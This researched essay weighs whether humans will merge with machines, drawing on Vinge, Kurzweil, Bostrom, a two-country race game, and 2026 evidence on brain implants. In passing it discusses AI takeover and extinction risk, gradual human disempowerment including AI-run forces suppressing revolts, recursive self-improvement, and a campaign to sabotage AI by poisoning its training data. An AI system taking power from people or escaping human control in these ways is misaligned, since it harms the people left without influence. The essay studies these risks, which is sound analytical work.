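Of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, only interfaces clearly produce a merged person. If each route has an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one produces superhuman intelligence. The chance of a merged person is 30 percent, or 51 percent if a network with human members also counts as a merger.

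According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom expects most of the routes to lead eventually to machine superintelligence, which is a different outcome from a merger. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* presents his account as a diagram in which enhanced people and better organisations speed up work on AI and brain emulation, the only two routes that produce superintelligence in its full form. More intelligent people would be better at building machines more intelligent than themselves, so even the routes that begin with humans might lead to an outcome that doesn't include them. Uploading is the main exception, if an upload counts as the person whose brain it copies.

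### The first route to arrive

When several technologies could lead to superhuman intelligence, the fastest may determine the outcome before the others arrive. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching a superhuman level, and brain interfaces have a 1 percent chance. If these chances stay constant, interfaces have roughly a 1 in 11 chance of getting there first. Adding a third route as fast as AI lowers that to 1 in 21. Each extra route makes superhuman intelligence more likely overall but makes a merger less likely to come first.

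In 2026, AI that improves itself was attracting money and researchers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead such work at OpenAI. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose.

How much an early lead matters depends on the speed of the change. In 2005 Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. No other route could catch up in a hard takeoff, since surgeons could hardly test an implant in that time. In a soft takeoff, interfaces might improve alongside AI. Vinge considered a hard takeoff plausible and perhaps likely. *Axios* adds that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far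 longer to change daily life, because companies would have to reorganise their work and governments would have to build up expertise. These delays might give the slower routes time, but they would not slow the machines' research.

### Whether AI could make a merger possible later

The best reply is that if superintelligent AI arrives before a merger, it could solve the problems that have held up brain interfaces, and people could then merge with it. Kurzweil expects roughly this order.

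Bostrom made a similar point about superintelligence. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, quotes Bostrom's claim that any of three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. The three forms are a mind much faster than a human one, a large collective of minds, and a mind of better quality. Wilks finds this odd for a mind that is only faster. Vinge had raised a similar doubt by asking whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would "add up to any human insight". The doubt is weaker for a fast mind at human level, because human researchers, unlike dogs, already know how to study brains and build electrodes, and a thousand years of research in a short time might be enough to create the other forms.

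The reply is therefore strong as a claim about what would be possible. It makes the slow progress of brain interfaces much weaker evidence against a merger, because a better researcher might overcome the obstacles. But a merger also requires that people survive the arrival of AI, that whoever controls the technology offers it to them, and that they accept. The AI would not need them as partners, since on this account it was superintelligent before anyone joined it. People would still have some reasons to merge, such as curiosity or a longer life, but they could get some of what they want, perhaps including cures for their diseases, from a separate AI without connecting their brains to it.

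### Lasting coexistence

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson suggests that humans and machines could end up "neither merging nor dominating, as much as coexisting". He argues that earlier turning points, such as the appearance of plants and animals, also ended in coexistence. But an observer would find the survivors coexisting in any case. Chaisson himself writes that evolution produces few winners and mostly losers, so the history he describes includes many forms that did not last.

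Evans and colleagues give a more detailed, modern version of Vinge's network route. They expect a society of people and AI agents in changing combinations, and reject the idea of a single superhuman mind. One person might direct many agents, or many people might share one, and anyone could move between such groups several times a day. They point out that people have long belonged to systems more capable than themselves. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts took part in such a system without merging with it or understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

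Evans and colleagues' evidence from AI is less helpful on whether humans would stay involved. In an earlier study, they found that models trained to reason step by step produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that encouraging the debate improved the answers. This suggests that reasoning from several perspectives works better than reasoning from one, but a single model produced all of them. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions. One trillion would mean 125 agents per person. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected to a similar proposal, saying that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI and not from the people.

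Coexistence would also have to last. If merging is possible and irreversible, each generation has to decline it again. If every generation had a 10 percent chance of merging for good, the chance of a merger within 20 generations, or about 500 years, would be 88 percent. This is probably the strongest argument that a merger will happen in the very long run, and it doesn't depend on which technology comes first. But it assumes that the chance never falls towards zero and that no other permanent outcome, such as extinction, happens before a merger.

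## The argument that no one can stop it

The third step of the merger argument is that a decision not to build superhuman intelligence could not last, because anyone who held back would lose to someone who did not. The step is necessary because if people could keep to such a decision, it would not matter how many routes lead to superhuman intelligence.

### What a ban would achieve

Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge first declared the Singularity inevitable in 1983 and added this argument from human competitiveness only ten years later. They suggest calling it the "competition explosion," to go with the intelligence explosion.

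Vinge applied the argument to safety measures as well as to bans. Engineers might build rules into a superhuman machine, but he thought any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This assumes that safety always reduces performance. Sometimes it does, but hospitals and banks have little use for a powerful machine they can't trust, so a developer can also win customers by making a reliable one.

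Vinge also thought people had some influence over the Singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that nobody may know which nudge is right. If those conditions can decide whether humans merge with machines or give way to them, a merger is not inevitable even on Vinge's account.

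Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view in an essay for *Wired* in 2000. He was alarmed by technologies that could copy themselves and called for relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous ones. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because it would be hard to end once it began. He also expected relinquishment to be harder to enforce than nuclear arms control. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and inspectors could measure radioactivity, but private companies were developing the new technologies for sale.

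Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that giving up technological progress "would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", a phrase he also used in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He added that a broad ban would drive research underground, giving terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on deadly knowledge. He also thought good and bad uses were too entangled to separate, and quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had written that modern medicine depends on the whole technological system. The philosopher Max More, also replying to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia".

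Kurzweil's economic argument concerns a country that gives up a technology while its rivals continue. That country may fall behind, but if its rivals stop too, none falls behind, although they all lose the benefits. The argument about underground research is strongest for technologies that need little equipment. A small group might hide a laboratory that works on viruses, but it could hardly hide an advanced chip factory or an enormous data centre for training the most capable AI.

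Kurzweil also conceded part of Joy's case. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would refuse to build anything that can reproduce itself in the natural environment. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad relinquishment should be. But if a profession can refuse to build self-copying robots, it could also refuse to put robots into healthy brains. Kurzweil sees no reason why it should, but his judgement that the robots are desirable doesn't show that people are unable to refuse them.

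### A race between two countries

Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. A simple game shows when this is true. Two countries each decide whether to race for superhuman AI or hold back. A country that races loses 2 points for doing so. The winner then gains 10 points and the loser loses 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, both score 0. Suppose that superhuman AI, whoever builds it, has a probability p of killing everyone, in which case each country loses 100 points instead of the usual gain or loss. The table shows one country's expected score.

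| This country | Its rival | Winning is safe (p = 0) | Winning may be fatal (p = 20%) | Winning is fatal (p = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 8 | −14 | −102 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 | −28 | −100 |
| Races | Races | −2 | −22 | −102 |

If winning is safe, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that races scores 8 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −2 instead of −10 if its rival races. So both countries race and score −2, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Vinge had in mind.

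The result reverses if both countries believe that winning is certainly fatal. Holding back then scores better whether the rival holds back (0 against −102) or races (−100 against −102). A country that holds back may still be destroyed if its rival races, but joining the race can't save it. Each country therefore holds back even if it expects the other to get there first, and this requires no treaty or trust between them.

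At intermediate levels of risk, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Against a rival that holds back, racing scores 8 − 110p, which is below zero once p exceeds about 7 percent. Against a rival that races, racing scores −2 − 100p and holding back scores −10 − 90p, so racing remains better until p reaches 80 percent. Between about 7 and 80 percent, each country does best by copying the other. If the risk is 20 percent, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 70 percent likely to race. The exact thresholds depend on the invented scores, and a country that dreads losing more would race at higher levels of risk.

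Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, compares several such games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She objects that people call AI development an arms race without checking whether its payoffs match those of one.

Vinge's conclusion can still hold if the players disagree about the danger, because a country that thinks winning is safe will race whatever the others believe. The more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one will think this. If each of 50 developers has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly dismissing the danger, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

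There may also be no single moment when a country wins. Vinge's argument was about every advance in automation, and most advances make money and kill no one. Countries that would never knowingly take a fatal step might still take many profitable ones, and nobody may know which one is fatal until someone has taken it. The game leaves out this possibility, which is probably the best reason to doubt that fear alone would end a race.

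### Theories of who decides

The game assumes that countries can choose, but scholars have long disagreed about how much choice societies have over technology. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a classic defence of determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, since inventors often make the same discovery at the same time and progress rarely skips a stage. He also argued that each generation of machines requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. But he limited the claim to a period in which capitalism had freed technical change and societies had barely begun to build institutions to direct it. If he was right, better institutions could bring technology under control.

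Other writers of the time described technology almost as an agent. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recalls them in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The historian Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", and the French philosopher Jacques Ellul thought that people choose, but under pressure to choose whatever works best. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave a less mysterious account. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. For example, a school may start to value whatever its tests can measure. Nothing forces the school to do this, but an observer might think the tests had determined its goals.

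Later scholars studied particular inventions and found people arguing and making decisions. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a well-known study of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was daring, but many women and older men thought it was dangerous, and for years nobody could have predicted which design would win. Such work helped make determinism unfashionable. In *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Garlock cites Winner's 2001 observation that academics no longer considered it stylish to discuss whether technology is inevitable.

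Determinism nevertheless survived outside universities, and to some extent inside them. Sally Wyatt's chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) distinguishes four uses of the idea:

- *Justificatory*: people appeal to unstoppable technology to defend a decision, for example when a company says that new machines leave it no choice but to cut jobs.
- *Descriptive*: scholars identify determinism in what other people say, usually in order to reject it.
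- *Methodological*: researchers start from the technology a society has and work out its effects, as Heilbroner did.
- *Normative*: critics warn that technology has grown too large and complex for democratic control, as Winner did.

The merger story often mixes analysis with justification. Kurzweil's warning of economic suicide, for example, is partly an analysis of what competition does to those who fall behind and partly a reason for continuing work he favours. The analysis can be correct even if the person offering it has an interest in the conclusion, but it needs its own evidence.

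Dafoe's own 2015 theory, military–economic adaptationism, comes closest to supplying that evidence. Historians often say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through, but Dafoe argues that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage by using it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. The theory explains why close studies and long histories give such different impressions. People have real choices in one workshop or one decade, but over centuries competition removes the societies whose choices put them at a disadvantage. Dafoe's example is farming, which spread although it probably made life worse for many people.

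Even the bicycle partly fits Dafoe's theory. Sporting cyclists laughed at the air-filled tyre until riders began to win races with it. People had disagreed about what made a bicycle good, but racing gave them a measure that was hard to dispute.

Dafoe's mechanism works only where competition is strong and the technology brings an advantage. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan's rulers sharply restricted gun-making from the seventeenth century, though other historians think he exaggerated how far the country gave up guns. Japan could keep this up for two centuries because it was at peace and had no powerful enemy nearby. That security ended when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon bought modern weapons. The case supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows that people can hold back a useful technology for a long time when rivalry is weak.

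The theory also does not support a merger in particular. Competition would push people towards brain implants only if people with implants outperformed both people without them and machines working alone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent AI scenarios for leaving out people's reactions. He examines two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which humans lose influence step by step rather than in a sudden takeover. He argues that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse and almost nobody fights back. Real societies have fought back, as when the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and when farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union because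 their institutions differ.

The criticism of the scenarios is fair, but Jedlička's examples do not show that resistance stops a technology. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also cites the Gauge Act of 1846, through which the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, but the act did not decide whether Britain would have railways. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state with AI-run security forces could suppress a revolt, whereas earlier rulers needed human soldiers, who might refuse to fire.

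### Technologies that people have held back

Joy's main example of successful relinquishment was biological weapons. The United States gave them up in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. The United States reasoned that such weapons are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a country that develops them also arms its future enemies. When a technology has these payoffs, a country is better off holding back even if its rival goes ahead.

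The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Vinge's prediction was correct in this case, since someone else did get the weapons. But the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from them, and the Americans lost nothing obvious by stopping. The treaty had no inspections, so the case is better evidence about unverified promises than about what a well-policed agreement could achieve.

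Human cloning has been restrained more successfully. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests the biological obstacles are falling. Thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child, even though the United States has never passed a federal ban. However, countries had little competitive reason to clone people. A country that did so would have to wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up, and would then have adults much like any others.

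The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm against editing the genes of embryos. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, although on the competition argument China might have welcomed the lead. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos, so the norm may only have delayed the technology.

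Grace gives a longer list, which includes nuclear power, geoengineering and some kinds of genetic modification. It also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her cases show that societies often forgo valuable technologies, sometimes without any treaty. They can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because she was looking for technologies that people had resisted. But Kelly's evidence for inevitability consists of inventions that people made, and her cases fill some of that gap.

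Of these cases, nuclear power best tests Kurzweil's claim about economic suicide because it is valuable to a whole economy. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and although the decision had real drawbacks, the country remained one of the world's largest economies. The closure did not stop France from keeping its reactors or China from building more. A country can therefore refuse a technology without ruining its economy, but the technology can still spread elsewhere.

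None of these cases proves that a refusal can be permanent. If a norm has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, it lasts 50 years on average and has about a 13 percent chance of surviving for a century. It has a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years, so the record on cloning fits such a norm about as well as it fits one that will never break. Defenders of the inevitability claim can always describe restraint as delay, so no finite record could refute it.

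A delay can still change what happens. A fifty-year delay would give other technologies time to arrive first and institutions time to develop, and most people now alive would die before Kurzweil's merger happened. The story is urgent because the merger is supposed to happen soon, and someone who says only that it will happen eventually has dropped that claim.

Preventing a merger would also require less restraint than preventing superhuman AI. One developer could be enough to create superhuman AI, so a ban might have to hold everywhere. Humanity would merge with machines only if billions of people accepted the technology. If a surgeon broke a ban on implants for healthy people, a few individuals would merge but humanity would not, just as one cloned child would not mean that humanity had begun to reproduce by cloning. The competition argument is therefore much stronger for the arrival of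 superhuman AI than for the merger that is supposed to follow.

### Calls for limits on AI

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

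By 2026 some opponents had moved on from petitions. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and a campaign to sabotage AI by corrupting the data that companies train it on. He also counts the earlier strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI, as part of the resistance. The strikers wanted protection at work, which an employer can grant without slowing AI research. Jedlička thinks the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but could grow. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did.

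*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of a leading AI laboratory, said in a podcast released on 6 December that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. He was not very confident that developers could start that process in full without anything going wrong for people, and concluded that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go. He called this a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

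In the same interview Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said humanity was already in it. He described a limit that would keep AI at a level where people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This would stop AI short of the singularity as Vinge defined it, the point beyond which prediction fails. In 2017 Altman wrote that probably nobody could stop the process, so he has moved at least somewhat towards thinking that governments can hold it back.

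He proposed a delay. He said it need not be "a forever limit", because he expects people to become more intelligent, and Sanders reports that he thinks human understanding will develop alongside the models. The limit is relative, so it would rise as people improved. This leaves room for a later merger and might even encourage one, because raising human intelligence would be a way to get permission for more powerful AI.

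The remarks did not commit OpenAI to anything. As the first column of the table shows, a company in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, so it makes sense that Altman looked to governments. A less generous explanation is that regulation could protect OpenAI from new competitors. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who complained in 2023 about chief executives who would make more money from such protection. Andreessen's firm, which produced the podcast, invests in such competitors.

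Altman's motives matter less than whether rivals and governments believe him about the danger. In the game, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once both countries put the risk above about 7 percent. Each can then hold back because the other does, but they still need some way to check that the other is holding back. Altman's limit would require governments to measure how intelligent an AI is compared with people, which is much harder than counting missiles.

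### Whether the belief makes itself true

In the game with a 20 percent risk, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is at least 70 percent likely to race. A country convinced that nobody can stop puts the likelihood well above that, so it races. Its rival sees this and races too, and both conclude that they were right. This is a simple version of Fisher and Severini's argument that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because competitors believed it was. They add that admitting how uncertain the forecast is would give governments and companies more room to act.

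For years, for example, chip companies planned their research around a shared roadmap based on Moore's law, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up with the schedule. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil considers whether Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy. He accepts that companies plan this way, but answers that computing had improved exponentially long before anyone formulated the law. That is a good reply about the overall trend, but the roadmap may still have helped to keep the trend going.

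Countries can also race against an opponent who has dropped out. American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany's project never came close, and by 1942 its leaders had given up on building a bomb quickly. The Allied project continued after Germany surrendered because the work was already well under way.

Expecting a merger can bring in money and researchers, and perhaps persuade people to accept the result, but it can't guarantee success. Jedlička compares these effects to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But a bank run needs only the customers' actions, whereas a brain implant can't work if biology prevents it, whatever people believe.

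Psychologists have tested whether people come to accept what they think is coming. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). They gave each group a different expert forecast, ranging from a clear win for George W. Bush to a clear win for Al Gore. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. People without a party did not. In a second experiment, 203 students judged possible changes in their tuition fees. The more likely a large change seemed, the more desirable they found it, even if it was an increase.

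Kristin Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying people just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force. Americans became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency after his inauguration. After Ontario banned smoking in certain public places, smokers recalled having smoked there less than smokers surveyed before the ban had reported. People had known for some time that each change was coming, but their attitudes still shifted noticeably when it happened. A merger forecast for 2045 may therefore do less to win people over than an implant their colleagues already use.

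The two sets of experiments make it plausible that talk of inevitability weakens opposition, but they don't show by how much. Neither set was about AI, and they measured attitudes only over days or weeks. In most cases people were reacting to an election or a law, and elections and laws have an authority that a technology forecast lacks.

Dotson (2015) argues that the constraints of daily life help shape people's ideas about who should control technology. Someone who cannot park a car or open a bank account without a smartphone has good reason to see smartphones as unavoidable, and may expect the same of implants. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinist stories among the groups that compete to shape AI policy, and recommends a more pragmatic approach to governing AI.

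Expecting a technology can also turn people against it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating a technological one. If enough workers believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might rebel before it could.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and the psychologist Gavan Fitzsimons told participants that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Participants who read that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits were more favourable to the idea than a comparison group. Those who read that the change was likely, but might still fail, were less favourable than the comparison group. If people react to technology in the same way, they may be more willing to accept a merger when its supporters call it inevitable than when they call it merely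 probable.

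## How closely brains and computers can be connected today

The merger Kurzweil predicts requires a far denser connection between brain and computer than any existing device provides. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) contrasted this connection with "one thin pipe between the brain and a non-biological system." He expected microscopic robots to work in billions of places in the brain at once and to multiply its hundred trillion connections by a million. In a 2014 talk, he described connecting the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to "a synthetic neocortex in the cloud", as quoted in a press release from Subsense (2026), a start-up he now advises. He now expects the first such links in the 2030s.

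Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and has said that its long-term purpose is a high-bandwidth link that would make people "symbiotic with AI". "We have a bandwidth problem," he said, arguing that fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote the remark to dispute it. Musk's argument assumes that the mind produces information faster than the body can send it out. Kurzweil's proposal does not need that assumption, because the added neurons would do some of the thinking themselves.

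### From neurons to a cursor

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, and most interfaces begin by detecting them. In a LIFE magazine cover story with the same title as Altman's post, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how surgeons fitted Neuralink's first implant in January 2024 to Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant, about the size of a quarter, sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.

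The computer then has to decode the signals. Arbaugh cannot move his hand, but his motor cortex is still active when he tries to. To train the software, a patient attempts a series of known movements, such as following a dot on a screen, while the computer records how fast the neurons near each electrode fire. In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's speed in each direction is a weighted sum of those firing rates, and training finds the weights that best reproduce the movements. Speech implants apply the same idea to attempts to move the lips, tongue and larynx. Their software estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

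These implants therefore detect attempts to move, which are a small part of what goes on in a mind. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates the connection. The implant lets him control a cursor, and he uses that cursor to enter any question he has for a chatbot.

Some interfaces also send signals into the brain. A small current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire, and the person may feel a touch or see a spot of light.

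*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) groups implants by whether the electrodes sit inside the cortex, on its surface, or in a vein of the brain. Electrodes inside the cortex can pick up single neurons but have to pierce the tissue. Electrodes on the surface or in a vein pick up the combined activity of many neurons.

### Bits per selection

Engineers usually measure an interface's speed in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose a person chooses among N equally likely targets and hits the intended one with probability P, and that mistakes fall evenly on the others. Under the standard formula, which Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues set out in a 2002 review, each selection carries:

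B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information in a perfect choice, and the other two, which are never positive, subtract the uncertainty that mistakes leave behind. With 36 targets, enough for the alphabet and ten digits, and 95 percent accuracy:

B = 5.17 − 0.07 − 0.47 ≈ 4.6 bits

Mistakes on one selection in twenty therefore reduce the information conveyed by about a tenth. At 50 percent accuracy, a selection would carry only 1.6 bits. A person who needs two seconds for each selection at 95 percent accuracy communicates at 2.3 bits per second.

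The formula overstates the information in ordinary writing because it treats all letters as equally likely, when a reader can usually guess what comes after "th". Zheng and Meister use the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that a character of English carries only about one bit in context. They calculate that an implant decoding imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute transmits 1.5 bits per second. If each character were an equally likely choice among 36, the same performance would count as nearly 8 bits per second. A figure in bits per second therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

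### Implants in use in 2026

Neuralink measures cursor speed with a test in which people click on squares in a grid. Any square may be the next target, so each click counts for several bits. Arbaugh, who could not use a mouse, reached 9.51 bits per second with the implant in mid-2024, his best result, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. That is about as fast as able-bodied people with a mouse, who reach 8 to 10 according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

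Neuralink had put its implant in 21 people by January 2026 and in more than 30 by November. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational and that Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part in the trial or for how long.

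University researchers have achieved the best-documented results in speech, using implants with up to 256 electrodes, compared with 1,024 in Neuralink's. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got about one word in four wrong. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis reported about 97 percent accuracy at roughly 32 words per minute for Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Harrell can now talk through his implant for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two other paralysed people typed at up to 22 words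 per minute with an implant from BrainGate, the research consortium whose trial also includes Harrell.

The table converts these results to a common scale, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. It doesn't account for errors, which makes the faster speech implant look better than it is.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at a presenter's pace | 160 words per minute | 13 |
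| Typing by hand, advanced typist | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Speech implant, about 75% accurate | 62 words per minute | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, about 97% accurate | 32 words per minute | 2.7 |
| Typing implant | 22 words per minute | 1.8 |
| Handwriting implant | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |

Communicating at 32 words a minute is a large gain for someone who cannot speak, but it is much slower than ordinary speech. Implants have so far only partly restored lost abilities, and none of these results gives a healthy person a reason to get an implant.

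Neuralink's rivals differ mainly in how deep they place their electrodes. Synchron threads them through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. In June, it was preparing its own pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the cortex. It raised $250 million in September, according to Dina's *'The brain can recover'* (2026). Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes inside the cortex. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing for 31 companies in the field, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink.

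### Complications and wear

The published evidence is too limited to establish how safe any of these implants is over many years. Tu lists problems reported in studies, including neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, side effects of stimulation, and changes in the devices' materials. The patient groups are small, some overlap, and follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any of the designs as generally safe.

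Neuralink said in January that it had seen no serious adverse events caused by the device, according to LatestLY. With 21 patients, that is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. If the device caused such an event in one patient in ten, a group of 21 would still have an 11 percent chance of having none.

A device can also fail without injuring anyone. Most of Arbaugh's threads came loose after the operation, leaving about 15 percent of his electrodes active, and he set his record only after engineers changed the software to get more from the remaining ones. In the second patient, about 39 percent of the electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Paradromics, which sells a competing design, argues that flexible polymer implants like Neuralink's tend to fail over time because moisture gets in or layers peel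 apart. That claim needs independent confirmation. Tu counts losing a function that a patient has come to depend on as a safety problem in itself. Harrell's case is more hopeful, since surgeons placed his electrodes in 2023 and he was still using them in 2026.

### Interfaces without surgery

Typing through a brain implant is slower than typing by hand, so few healthy people will agree to the surgery. A mass merger would therefore probably need an interface that works without opening the skull. Electrodes on the scalp already do, but the signals that reach them are too blurred to show what small groups of neurons are doing.

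Several companies are trying ultrasound instead. When neurons fire, more blood flows to them, and sound waves scattered by red blood cells can show where. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that a general-purpose interface has to cover much of the brain, while a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of it. In June the company published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. The image shows anatomy, and decoding thoughts would be a much larger step. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond, whereas neurons fire in milliseconds, so the method is slower than electrodes but covers more of the brain. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions Bridge Neurotech, which raised $13.5 million for a similar approach.

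Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026 and is still at the research stage. It too plans to use ultrasound, along with molecules that would connect to neurons in place of electrodes, and to avoid implants in brain tissue.

The startup Subsense is closest to Kurzweil's own idea. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil became an adviser in September. Its users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would direct the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the announcement, the company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. Subsense has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and describes itself as preclinical, meaning it has not begun trials in people.

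Even if the particles work, they would be much simpler than the robots Kurzweil described in 2001. Those were to be "intelligent" machines that could interact with neurons and replace a person's sensory signals with those of a virtual world. He said then that animal experiments had already shown the basic feasibility, and the company he advises is still working with animals 25 years later.

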